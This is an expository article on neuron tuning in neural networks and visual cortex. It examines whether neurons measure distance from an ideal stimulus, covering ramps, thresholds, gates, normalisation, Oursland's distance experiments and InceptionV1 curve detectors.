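# Asymmetric, thresholded and gated tuning in neural networks, and the limits of the prototype view of neurons

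## What it means to say that a neuron measures distance from an ideal stimulus

A neuron in an artificial neural network takes in many numbers and outputs one. Researchers ask much the same question about these neurons as about nerve cells, which is what inputs make them respond and how strongly. They usually answer by naming an ideal stimulus. A unit in an image classifier becomes "the dog-snout neuron", and a cell in a monkey's visual cortex becomes the cell for a certain face. Most people then suppose that the response fades as the input looks less like the snout or the face, which is a poor guess for many neurons. Some respond more strongly the further an input lies in one direction. Some don't respond until a certain level is reached, or respond only when a second condition holds. Some have one meaning when their output is positive and another when it is negative.

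### The parts of a neuron

Take a neuron with two inputs, the redness and the roundness of a patch of an image. The neuron multiplies each input by a fixed number, its weight, adds up the results, and then adds one more fixed number, the bias. Training sets all of these. Say the weights are 3 and 4 and the bias is −2.5. A tomato, with redness 0.6 and roundness 0.8, then gives 1.8 + 3.2 − 2.5 = 2.5. This sum is the pre-activation. For a list of inputs $x$, a list of weights $w$ and a bias $b$, it is

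$$z = w \cdot x + b,$$

where the dot product $w \cdot x$ means "multiply the matching entries and add".

The neuron then passes $z$ through a nonlinear function, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) defines as the larger of zero and the pre-activation. The tomato's 2.5 is unchanged. A patch with redness 0.5 and no roundness has a pre-activation of −1, so the output is 0. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, neurons sit in stages called MLP blocks. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" to mean one unit in the middle layer of such a block, which outputs a single number.

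Two inputs make a point on a plane, and a few thousand inputs make a point in a space with a few thousand dimensions. For the tomato neuron, the direction (0.6, 0.8) points the same way as the weights, and each step of length 1 along it raises the pre-activation by 5. Moving along a line at right angles to it, towards rounder but less red, leaves the pre-activation unchanged, so all the patches on that line give the same response and form a level set. The line where the pre-activation is zero splits the plane into a silent side and an active side, and the active side is the neuron's half-space.

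*Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* separates three uses of the word "feature": the basic steps of the algorithm that a network runs, a salient property of the input that the network represents and that someone can manipulate to change its behaviour, and, in theoretical work, something that the theorist assumes to exist. In discussions of tuning, a feature is a property of the input, such as redness or "this text is in French". A network may represent such a property in one neuron or in a pattern over many.

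A transformer also keeps a running vector, the residual stream, that each layer reads from and adds to. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an MLP neuron's contribution to this stream as its activation times a fixed vector, so a neuron with activation 2 and output vector $v$ adds $2v$. The idea of an ideal stimulus concerns only what makes the neuron fire, not what it then adds.

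A tuning curve plots a neuron's response against one property of the input. *A mixture of sparse coding models explaining properties of face neurons* describes how Freiwald and colleagues estimated such curves for cells in the monkey brain. They drew cartoon faces with 19 adjustable parameters, each running from −5 to +5, and varied all of them at random. For each value of one parameter, they averaged a cell's responses to every face that had that value. Each curve therefore averages over the other 18 parameters, so a hump in it does not determine how the response varies with them.

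### Three claims in one

The prototype view of neurons bundles together three claims that can come apart:

1. One best input. There is a single input to which the neuron responds more strongly than to any other.
2. Evenness. The response changes alike in every direction from some central point, so that it depends only on distance from that point.
3. Gradualness. No step that is small compared with the spread of the data changes the response by much.

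A Gaussian bump satisfies all of these claims. Its response at distance $d$ from the centre is $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets the width. The response is 1 at the centre, about 0.61 at a distance of one $\sigma$, 0.14 at two, and 0.01 at three. Other shapes satisfy only some of the claims.

| Response | One best input | Even | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round Gaussian bump | yes | yes | yes |
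| Gaussian bump ten times wider in one direction | yes | no | yes |
| Round bump that sinks slowly to 0.9, then drops to 0 at a set distance | yes | yes | no |
| Ring, strongest at a set distance from a point and fading on both sides | no | yes | yes |
| The tomato neuron | no | no | yes |

The stretched bump is the mildest failure. A car neuron might tolerate any colour but only a narrow range of viewing angles, and "car from the front" would still be a fair label. Its tuning could even be made even by measuring distance in each direction in units of the bump's width in that direction. But the more freely we can redefine distance, the less the claim of evenness rules out.

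The distance description fits the tomato neuron even less well. ReLU has no upper limit, so an input of (6, 8), ten times as red and as round as the tomato, gives 47.5, and scaling it up further gives more. Distance from the tomato is also a bad guide to the response. The patch (1.4, 0.2), very red and hardly round, lies at a distance of 1 and gives 2.5, the same as the tomato, while the patch (0.3, 0.4) is only half as far away and gives 0.

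Yet the same neuron can have a symmetric, bump-shaped tuning curve if its inputs lie on a circle. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) uses such stimuli, so a ReLU unit's response depends only on the angle between the stimulus and the unit's weights. If redness and roundness always lay on a circle of radius 1 (allowing negative values), the tomato neuron's response would be $5\cos\theta - 2.5$ wherever that is positive, where $\theta$ is the angle from the tomato. It would peak at the tomato, fall off equally on both sides, and reach zero 60 degrees away. Whether the prototype view fits therefore depends on where the inputs lie as well as on the weights.

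### Where the view comes from

Some networks are designed to compute distances. Broomhead and Lowe (1988), in *Multivariable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*, described the radial basis function network, in which each hidden unit has a centre $y$ and takes as its input the squared distance $\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2$ instead of a dot product. The unit applies a function to that distance, and the output layer takes a weighted sum over the units. The centres could be training examples, in which case a unit's prototype was a real data point. These units divide the input space with spheres instead of the flat boundaries of dot-product units. Broomhead and Lowe saw this as an advantage because a single hidden layer could then handle a class whose members lie in separate regions. One of their examples was exclusive-or, which is 1 for the inputs 01 and 10 and 0 for 00 and 11, and can be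 computed with one bump centred on 01 and another on 10. The design guarantees only that a unit responds equally to all inputs at the same distance from its centre. Broomhead and Lowe left the choice of function open, and a single peak with a gradual fall requires something like a Gaussian.

Modern deep learning rarely uses such networks, as Oursland (2024), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance*, concedes while looking for distances inside ordinary ones. Oursland contrasts an "intensity" reading, where a large activation means that a feature is strongly present, with a "distance" reading, where a *small* activation means that the input is close to a prototype. Mahalanobis distance counts how many standard deviations a point lies from the mean of a cluster, allowing for the cluster's shape. Along one principal direction $v$ of a cluster with mean $\mu$ and variance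 $\lambda$ in that direction, it comes to

$$\frac{|v \cdot (x - \mu)|}{\sqrt{\lambda}} = |w \cdot x + b|, \qquad w = \frac{v}{\sqrt{\lambda}}, \quad b = -\frac{v \cdot \mu}{\sqrt{\lambda}}.$$

The right-hand side is a neuron with an absolute value in place of the ReLU. Oursland proposes on theoretical grounds, without experiments, that the mean $\mu$ represents the neuron's "ideal" input.

The algebra is correct, but a single unit measures distance along only one direction, which is less than the word "ideal" suggests. Its output is zero at $\mu$ and at every other point on the flat boundary through $\mu$, so identifying a location takes several units. A ReLU unit is even less specific, because its output is zero on one whole side of the boundary. *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics* (2024) places an absolute-value unit's boundary through the middle of the data and a ReLU unit's boundary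 at the edge, so that everything on the ReLU unit's zero-output side counts as being at distance zero. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) treats that whole half-space as the prototype. For the tomato neuron, the prototype would then be every input that is not sufficiently like a tomato. Looking at one neuron alone can't settle whether its output represents a distance or an intensity, since, as Oursland notes, the next layer's weights can flip the sign and turn the first into the second.

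Neuroscience arrived at the prototype picture separately, by asking how brains recognise faces. Cao (2025) describes two opposed accounts. In the exemplar-based model, highly selective neurons form explicit representations of faces. In the feature-based model, recognising one person takes many neurons, each of which responds to many faces that share a feature such as shape or skin tone. Carlin and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses*, expressed a similar contrast mathematically. They treated each face as a point in a space with the average face at the origin and more distinctive faces further out. An exemplar unit has a preferred location, with a Gaussian response around it. A ramp unit has a preferred direction, and its response rises along that direction, though in their version it can level off. Chang and Tsao (2017), in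 *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, called the idea that face cells encode specific identities a "long-standing assumption" and set out to overturn it.

High selectivity alone is not enough to distinguish between these accounts. A cell that fires for one face in a thousand may have a narrow bump around that face, or it may equally have a ramp with a high threshold that only that face in the test set is far enough out to cross.

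For artificial networks, the prototype view probably owes more to working habits than to any theory. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes two ways of finding a unit's "preferred stimuli". A researcher can search a large dataset for them, or can synthesise an input that drives the unit as hard as possible, a technique known as activation maximisation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) states the second task as finding

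$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the unit's activation, and tackles it by gradient ascent: start from some image, work out which small change would raise the activation fastest, make that change, and repeat. Olah and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, described the resulting pictures as "idealized examples of what the network is trying to find".

Both methods return a preferred stimulus even if the neuron doesn't have one. In any finite dataset, some input must score highest. With gradient ascent on the tomato neuron, the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere on the active side, so with a step size of 0.1 every step adds 2.5 to the activation, which grows without limit. The final picture depends on when the researcher stops, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* leaves the stopping rule, among other settings, to the user. If gradient ascent starts on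 the silent side, it doesn't move, because the gradient there is zero. Neurons deep in an image network are more complicated functions of the pixels, and they do have a true maximum because pixels have a limited range, but that maximum may be at the edge of the range.

*Feature Visualization* warned that optimisation generally yields one extreme example, while a dataset lets a researcher look across the full range of activations. In 2020, researchers studying the curve-detecting neurons of the image classifier InceptionV1 wrote that people who look at a synthesised image often imagine a neuron that fires strongly for similar inputs and gradually less as the resemblance weakens. The neuron could instead, they noted, behave quite differently at ordinary activations, or respond weakly to a second class of stimulus that the image does not hint at.

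The habit persisted into November 2026, when Shone and Dunlap were still choosing neurons partly by their top-activating passages and by automated descriptions. Some observations do fit the idea that a neuron's activation fades with distance from an ideal stimulus. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a Titanic neuron in a language model that also activates weakly for more general voyages and the steam engines of the era. This pattern is consistent with distance from a prototype, but also with activation that keeps rising along a direction, if the Titanic lies far along it and other ships less far.

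### Ramps, thresholds, cliffs, gates and poles

A ramp is a response that keeps rising along one direction and stays flat along directions at right angles to it. For face cells, *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes it as $r = c \cdot f + c_0$, where $f$ lists the features of a face, $c$ is the cell's preferred axis and $c_0$ is a constant. If a cell's axis runs from narrow faces to wide ones, a wider face always gives a larger response, and changing only the skin tone has no effect. The highlights of Chang and Tsao's paper, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Deciphering the Enigma of How Faces are Encoded in the Brain* (2017), use the term "flat tuning" for the constant response in those other directions. A population of such cells forms an axis code. Given enough different axes, the combined responses determine the position of any face, although no single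 cell represents a particular person.

A threshold is an input level below which the unit gives no response. The tomato neuron's threshold is halfway from the origin to the tomato, and its response rises linearly above that point, so a neuron can have both a threshold and a graded response. *Machine learning with neural networks* traces the choice of ReLU to a simple model of the nerve cell, which similarly spikes only once its membrane potential exceeds a critical value.

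People easily confuse a threshold with a cliff, which is a large change in response over a stretch of input that is small compared with the spread of the data. In texts whose dates span two centuries, a neuron that outputs 0 for every year up to 1999 and 10 for every year from 2000 has a cliff. A single ReLU does not have one, because its output rises steadily from zero, and larger weights scale this ramp up without changing its shape. A cliff requires the response to level off again, which two ReLU units can produce together. If one starts rising steeply at 0.50, and another with the same slope starts at 0.51 and is subtracted from the first, the difference rises sharply between 0.50 and 0.51 and then stays constant.

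A gate multiplies a neuron's response by a second quantity computed from the same input. Suppose a neuron's response grows with how much a passage concerns money, and a gate multiplies that response by 1 in a legal contract and by 0 anywhere else. The neuron would not respond to a novel about bankers. If half the test passages were contracts, a tuning curve for money averaged over all the passages would have half the slope it has within contracts, and it would not reveal the gate. Many current language models use a design called SwiGLU, which gives every MLP neuron a gate.

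A ReLU neuron's output is never negative, but some other neurons can have negative activations. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a neuron's poles as the two signs of its activation. A neuron might activate positively on past-tense verbs and negatively on recipes. If its output vector is $v$, an activation of 2 adds $2v$ to the residual stream and an activation of −2 adds $-2v$, so the neuron pushes the model's output in opposite directions on verbs and recipes. An ideal stimulus, found by looking for the highest activation, describes one pole at best. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name John when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron does this entirely through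 negative activations, the only ones that occur when its gate is open, and the automated description of when it activates does not mention John.

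## When a dot product behaves like a distance

The tomato neuron has a symmetric peak when its inputs lie on a circle, although its formula contains no distance. The peak follows from a short piece of algebra. For an input $x$ and any fixed point $p$, multiplying out the squared distance between them gives

$$\|x-p\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|p\|^2 - 2\,p\cdot x,$$

where $\|x\|$ is the length of $x$. If every input has the same length, the first two terms on the right are constants, and only $p\cdot x$ varies from one input to the next. A larger dot product then always means a smaller distance. Sorting the inputs by their dot product with $p$ gives the same order as sorting them by closeness to $p$, so the neuron's responses to those inputs can't settle which of the two it computes.

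Ranking inputs by their dot product with a prototype $p$ doesn't determine where the prototype is. Replacing $p$ with $5p$ multiplies every dot product by five but doesn't change the ranking, so any positive multiple of $p$ would serve equally well as the ideal input.

Maruyama, Girosi and Poggio (1992), in *A Connection between GRBF and MLP*, extended this to whole networks by comparing Gaussian radial basis function networks with networks of sigmoid units, which pass the pre-activation through an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. For inputs of length 1, sigmoid units can always imitate the same number of Gaussian units, and their weights then act as templates. Gaussian units can imitate the same number of sigmoid units only if each sigmoid unit's bias is below $-\|w\|$. Since $w\cdot x$ can't exceed $\|w\|$ on the unit sphere, this condition keeps the pre-activation negative and the unit's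 output below 0.5. With a much higher bias, the unit saturates and its response has a flat top. When Maruyama and colleagues trained small networks on five simple functions, some units violated the condition.

Input vectors of equal length occur in practice. Maruyama and colleagues give the example of NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. Its 203 input units formed seven groups of 29, with exactly one unit switched on in each group, so every input vector had length $\sqrt{7}$.

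### The same neuron on and off the circle

Suppose a ReLU neuron has weights (1, 0) and bias −0.8. For an input on the circle of radius 1, at angle $\theta$ from the weights, it outputs $\cos\theta - 0.8$ when that is positive and zero otherwise. The response is 0.20 at 0°, 0.17 at 15°, 0.07 at 30°, and zero beyond about 37°. A plot of these values against the angle would make (1, 0) look like the neuron's preferred input.

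Compare it with a unit that really does measure distance from $p = (1, 0)$:

$$g(x) = \max\left(0,\; 0.2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x-p\|^2\right).$$

On the unit circle, $\tfrac{1}{2}\|x-p\|^2$ equals $1-\cos\theta$, so the two units agree exactly at every angle. Elsewhere they generally don't.

| Input | ReLU neuron | Distance unit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 30° round the circle | 0.07 | 0.07 |
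| (2, 0), twice as long | 1.20 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0), half as long | 0 | 0.08 |
| (1, 1) | 0.20 | 0 |
| (1, 1) rescaled to length 1 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the input from (1, 0) to (2, 0) makes the ReLU neuron respond six times as strongly and reduces the distance unit's response to zero. Changing the input from (1, 0) to (1, 1) has no effect on the ReLU neuron, because its second weight is zero. But rescaling (1, 1) to length 1 gives (0.71, 0.71), whose first entry is below the neuron's threshold of 0.8, so the neuron's response drops to zero.

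So a peaked curve along one path does not establish that a neuron has a prototype. The path may have created the peak.

### What normalisation does inside a transformer

Transformers come close to giving every MLP neuron inputs of equal length. Current language models normalise the residual stream's vector immediately before each MLP block and each attention block, as *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, break the original method, LayerNorm, into three steps:

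1. Subtract the mean from every entry, which removes the part of the vector that points along (1, 1, …, 1).
2. Scale what remains to length 1.
3. Multiply by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries.

The vector (3, 1, −1, 1) has a mean of 1. Subtracting the mean gives (2, 0, −2, 0), and dividing by the standard deviation gives approximately (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0), which has length 2, or $\sqrt{4}$. Starting from (6, 2, −2, 2) gives the same result, so the original length is lost.

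*Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) notes that Llama models use RMSNorm. RMSNorm skips the mean subtraction, but this probably makes little difference, since Gupta and colleagues found that the vectors inside language models have, on average, no component along (1, 1, …, 1) anyway.

The neurons' inputs don't lie exactly on a sphere, though. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the vectors end up slightly inside the sphere. The learned parameters have a larger effect. Both methods multiply each entry by its own gain, and LayerNorm then adds a bias. According to *Traveling Words* (2023), the gains stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid and the biases move its centre.

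On an ellipsoid, dot products and distances no longer rank points in the same order. Suppose a gain of 2 doubles the first entry of every point on the unit circle. The neuron with weights (1, 0) and bias −0.8 now responds most to (2, 0), with an output of 1.20. The point (1.33, 0.75) is closer to the weight vector, at a distance of 0.82 rather than 1, but gives an output of only 0.53.

This problem has an easy fix. Write $\hat{x}$ for the normalised vector before the gains $\gamma$ and biases $\beta$ act on it, and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry. The neuron's pre-activation is then

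$$w\cdot(\gamma\odot\hat{x}+\beta)+b = (\gamma\odot w)\cdot\hat{x} + (w\cdot\beta + b).$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary neuron whose input is a point on the sphere, with weights $\gamma\odot w$ and a different bias. The gains therefore change the prototype direction, but the equivalence between dot products and distances still holds. In the example, the new weights are (2, 0), and the response peaks at 0° and falls to zero at 66°.

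On the sphere, much of the prototype view holds for neurons without a gate, because each has one best input and its response depends only on the angle from it. Whether the response looks like a bump in practice depends on where real text lies. The cosine falls by only 0.015 between 0° and 10°, but by 0.17 between 80° and 90°. If all the text that activates a neuron lies at least 60° from its weights, no text produces the best input, and the response is close to a ramp over the inputs that do occur.

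Normalisation also makes a transformer neuron depend on parts of the residual stream that have nothing to do with its weights, just as rescaling (1, 1) did. Suppose we add a vector at right angles to both the stream and the neuron's weights. If the vector is as long as the stream, it multiplies the cosine by 0.71, which could easily push the neuron below its threshold. If it is one tenth as long, it multiplies the cosine by 0.995, which would rarely matter.

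### Flat, closed and curved level sets

The two kinds of unit have differently shaped level sets, the sets of inputs that give the same output. The ReLU neuron gives 0.07 everywhere on the vertical line where the first entry is 0.87. The distance unit gives 0.07 on a circle of radius 0.52 around (1, 0). The line and this circle cross the unit circle at the same two points, 30° either side of (1, 0), which is why measurements taken only on the unit circle can't distinguish the two units. With more inputs, the lines become infinite flat sheets and the circles become spheres centered on the prototype.

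*Understanding neurons using response geometry* explains that an activation function applied to a single weighted sum can change the spacing of the level sets but can't bend them. ReLU also merges the half-space where the neuron is silent into a single level set. The essay examines two-dimensional slices through the space of images, with a neuron's most exciting image along one axis. If the level sets bend away from the origin, adding unrelated noise to that image weakens the response, so the neuron is more selective than one with flat level sets. If they bend towards the origin, the neuron tolerates some change in the image. For example, a complex cell in visual cortex responds to an edge whichever side of it is bright.

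The circle problem arises in colour vision. Christenson, Sanz Diez and colleagues (2024), in *Hue selectivity from recurrent circuitry in Drosophila*, represented each colour a fruit fly can see as an arrow from white, with hue as its direction and saturation as its length. A neuron that only adds and subtracts photoreceptor signals has a cosine-shaped peak around any circle of constant saturation, so it could be mistaken for a neuron tuned to one hue. The researchers therefore varied saturation as well as hue, using mixtures of six coloured lights, and recorded from four types of neuron that receive photoreceptor signals.

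A linear model described one type, Tm5c, about as well as more complicated models did. The types Tm5a, Tm5b and Tm20 needed a model with curved level sets, and adding an output nonlinearity to the linear model barely helped. In a simulation based on the fly's wiring diagram, Christenson and colleagues could reproduce these responses only when the neurons also exchanged signals with one another. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* reports a similar result for an artificial network whose units inhibit each other. Level sets that bend away from the origin are a general property of that network. The neurons in an ordinary MLP layer aren't connected to each other, so the layer can't bend level sets in this way.

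Researchers can also search for a level set directly. *The iso-response method* describes how Horwitz and Hass looked for colours that made a cell in monkey visual cortex fire at the same rate, and plotted them by how strongly each activated the three types of cone in the retina. Wang and Ponce (2022) recount in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* that some of the resulting surfaces were flat, while others were ellipsoids or cups.

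A level set that is flat in one set of coordinates may be curved in another. A neuron deep in an image network has flat level sets in terms of the previous layer's outputs, but usually not in terms of pixels. Wang and Ponce studied the shape of level sets in image space, first in monkeys. For each recording site, they searched for an image that excited the site strongly, using a generative model that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. They then measured responses to a grid of images around that image. At high response levels, the level sets were generally closed loops, and sharp isolated peaks were more common in later visual areas than in earlier ones.

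These loops are weaker evidence for a prototype than they look. Wang and Ponce kept the norm of the 4,096-number vector fixed, because changing it mostly changes the image's contrast, so their grid lay on a hemisphere. A unit that computed one weighted sum of those numbers would also have produced closed loops around its peak, because the level sets of a weighted sum are flat, and a flat surface cuts a sphere in a circle.

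Their experiment on an artificial network avoids this problem because its search was not confined to a hemisphere. They took 60 units from each of six layers of an image classifier and ran 792,000 searches for the images nearest to and farthest from each unit's best image that produced a chosen activation. In the next-to-last layer, the farthest image around a given peak was on average only 1.77 times as far away as the nearest. The ratio was much larger in the middle layers, so activation barely changed in some directions and fell steeply in others. Searches from random starting points also found images with the same activation much further away, on what appeared to be separate peaks.

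Wang and Ponce conclude that late units behave like round bumps near a peak but not across the whole image space. The local result also depends on how one measures distance between images. They used a perceptual measure derived from the features of deep networks, and the same peaks might be less round under a different measure.

### Oursland's case that small outputs mean closeness

On a sphere, a large output means that the input is close to the prototype. Oursland's distance reading, in which a small output means closeness, is nearly the opposite. A single absolute-value unit covers only one direction, whereas the full Mahalanobis distance combines all $d$ principal directions:

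$$D(x) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\left(v_i\cdot(x-\mu)\right)^2}{\lambda_i}}.$$

Each absolute-value unit can compute the square root of one term in the sum. The summed outputs of two ReLU units can replace it, since $|z| = \max(0,z) + \max(0,-z)$. Oursland points out that units learning such directions don't have to find the principal ones, because once the data are rescaled to have equal variance in every direction, any rotation of the axes works as well.

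*Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics* (Oursland, 2024) tests the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Oursland trained networks with one hidden layer, using either ReLU or absolute value as the activation function, then altered the hidden units' pre-activations. Each experiment was repeated 20 times. If a network relies on small values near the boundary, shifting the pre-activations should hurt its accuracy. If it relies on large values, scaling them or clipping them at a maximum should hurt more. The table gives accuracy on the training images.

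| Change to the pre-activations | ReLU | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.33% | 99.99% |
| Scaled to 10% | 98.10% | 99.98% |
| Scaled to 1,000% | 98.33% | 99.99% |
| Clipped at 50% of the maximum | 98.14% | 99.60% |
| Clipped at 10% of the maximum | 87.56% | 71.05% |
| Shifted by −10% of the range | 96.55% | 86.25% |
| Shifted by +10% of the range | 96.31% | 81.40% |
| Shifted by +25% of the range | 81.60% | 23.43% |

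The scaling results neither support nor undermine Oursland's conclusion that the networks rely mainly on distances. Multiplying every pre-activation by 10 multiplies every output of a ReLU or absolute-value unit by 10. Apart from the output layer's fixed biases, the scores for the ten digits then grow by the same factor, so the highest score usually stays the highest, whatever the hidden units represent.

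The sensitivity to shifts is real, but we would also expect it if large outputs signal features. A shift moves a ReLU unit's threshold, which changes the set of inputs that activate it. On the unit circle, the pre-activation of the neuron with weights (1, 0) and bias −0.8 runs from −1.8 to 0.2, so adding 10% of that range moves its cutoff from 37° to 53°. The neuron then responds to many more inputs, which makes it a worse detector.

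Clipping is the more informative test, and its results are mixed. Both networks perform well when Oursland clips the top half of the range, so they don't need to distinguish large values from very large ones. But in both networks, clipping at 10% of the maximum harms performance more than shifting by 10% of the range. The two percentages don't measure the same amount of disruption, so this doesn't refute the distance account, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that large values hardly matter. Oursland acknowledges that the evidence on large values is less conclusive, and that nobody has defined an "intensity" feature precisely enough to rule one out.

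In a follow-up paper, *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics*, Oursland (2025) tried to force networks to use one representation or the other. The standard training loss rewards a high score for the correct digit. Placing a second activation function after the output layer makes every score at least zero, so the correct digit has to produce a large value. Reversing the sign afterwards means the correct digit has to produce a small value instead, which Oursland treats as a distance.

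| Value required for the correct digit | ReLU | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 96.62% | 95.87% |
| Large | 56.31% | 95.95% |
| Small | 96.46% | 92.25% |

The ReLU results fit the theory and the absolute-value results go against it, even though absolute value is more closely linked to Mahalanobis distance. Oursland also gives a simpler explanation for the collapse to 56% (47% elsewhere in the paper). For any given digit, nine images in ten show a different one, so training mostly pushes each output down. A ReLU output that reaches zero for every image has no gradient and stops learning, which happened to a third of the outputs. Reversing the sign prevents this by making training mostly push the outputs up. This effect comes from how ReLU outputs train and need not reflect any preference for distances.

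Oursland then replaced the output layer with one that computes a weighted distance from a learned point for each digit. Accuracy rose to between 97.3% and 97.6%, and hardly varied between runs. But the layer did equally well whether an image had to be near the correct digit's point or far from it, so the gain doesn't show that networks are biased toward closeness.

The latest version of the theory concedes more. Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, revised in July 2026, states that a layer's computation is the same whether one reads its outputs as distances or as confidences. The paper's main result concerns a loss of the form $L = \log\sum_j e^{-d_j}$, for which

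$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_j} = -\frac{e^{-d_j}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k}}.$$

If the distances are 1 and 2, for example, the nearer prototype receives 73% of the learning signal and the other receives 27%. As Oursland says, the formula holds for any numbers $d_j$, so it can't show that the numbers inside a network are distances.

The same paper extends the distance reading to attention, where a transformer takes dot products between a query vector from one position in the text and key vectors from other positions. The squared distance between a query $q$ and a key $k$ is $\|q\|^2 - 2q \cdot k + \|k\|^2$. The $\|q\|^2$ term is the same for every key, so it cancels when the model compares keys, but the $\|k\|^2$ term cancels only if all keys have the same length. For the query (1, 0), the key (3, 0) scores three times as high as the key (1, 0), even though (3, 0) is two units from the query and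 (1, 0) is identical to it.

Oursland's experiments all use networks with a single hidden layer, on images that fall into ten fairly distinct clusters, which is about the most favourable setting for prototypes. None of these networks has a residual stream or normalisation layers. The 2024 paper leaves open how distances would combine across many layers. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* later obtained digit prototypes, but also from a single-layer network, and one designed to compute distances. The claim that ordinary neurons measure closeness through small outputs is still a conjecture for large language models.

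## Peaked and ramp-shaped tuning in curve detectors and face cells

The best case for the prototype view in an artificial network comes from ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that each respond to curves in a particular orientation. In 2020, researchers published several months' work on these neurons, much of it on unit 379 of layer 3b (3b:379).

### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

When the researchers rotated natural images, each neuron's response formed a roughly Gaussian bump around its preferred orientation. As one neuron stopped firing, another started, so together the ten neurons covered most orientations. Colour, brightness and texture made little difference to the responses. Activation maximisation produced a curve every time, even when the researchers added a reward for varied images, so the neurons probably don't have a second, equally strong preferred stimulus.

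The responses of 3b:379 to ordinary photographs are also consistent with this. Its pre-activation averaged about −200, and it fired in about 11% of cases. One of the researchers hand-labelled over 800 images, with equal numbers from each band of activation. Without seeing the activations, the researcher labelled each image as a matching curve, an imperfect curve, unrelated, or a curve turned more than 45° from the preferred orientation. The labels separated cleanly, with matching curves at the top of the range and flawed ones, such as those that were too flat or slightly turned, at weaker positive activations. Some images labelled "unrelated" also activated the neuron, but the researchers traced the inputs responsible and found faint curves in many of them. The labeller had seen so many curves by then that afterimages made the faint ones hard to judge.

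Strong responses are rare, though, because the frequency of an activation above zero falls exponentially with its size. Most of the images that make the neuron fire weakly are not of curves. The researchers therefore weighted each activation by its size times its frequency, so an activation of 10 in one image per thousand counts as much as an activation of 0.1 in one image in ten. By this measure, matching and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire, but 45% is a large share to explain as error.

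The researchers also drew curves so they could vary orientation and curvature separately. The best drawings activated 3b:379 by up to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average. The neuron's tuning is again a stretched bump, narrow in orientation and wide in radius. Even a straight edge, which is a curve with an infinite radius, produces a partial response in a narrow band of orientations. Orientation and radius also interact. A tight curve activates the neuron over a wider range of orientations than a shallow one, because a tight curve itself contains more orientations.

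The idea that responses change gradually has less support. Barely perceptible changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature moved the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers saw the same sensitivity in other families of neurons, as early as the network's second layer. A tuning curve averaged over many photographs would smooth out these jumps.

The neuron's negative pre-activations are even harder to reconcile with a prototype. The most negative values came from curves turned more than 45° away from the neuron's preferred orientation, while straight lines and images without arcs tended to give values near zero. If the response simply faded with distance from an ideal curve, we might expect images without any curve to give the lowest values. ReLU hides this difference, but before it is applied, the neuron looks more like a ramp that runs from opposing curves, through images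 with no curve, to matching ones. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes cells in visual area V4 that are similarly graded between their most and least activating images.

The peak in the orientation tuning curve is weak evidence for a prototype, because orientation is circular and a plain weighted sum over a circle also has a peak. The pre-activation of 3b:379 is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.

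Clean, single-peaked tuning is also somewhat specific to layer 3b. Curve neurons in the previous layer also respond weakly to curves rotated 180° from their preferred orientation. One neuron in the next layer seems to prefer upward-facing curves but also responds at two other angles, and photographs suggest that it actually detects the tops of cups and pans.

Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, showed a bent wire, a scooter and a human head from different angles to two other image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16. Most units in the last three layers had several peaks in their tuning curves, whereas most neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a region for recognising objects, have one roughly Gaussian peak as such a wire turns. AlexNet's third-last layer did contain some narrow Gaussian-like peaks, but they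 came in pairs, perhaps because the network's training images included mirror-flipped copies. All of these layers are close to the output, so the result doesn't contradict the work on curve detectors, but it does suggest that a curve detector is not a typical unit.

### Ramps in the responses to cartoon faces

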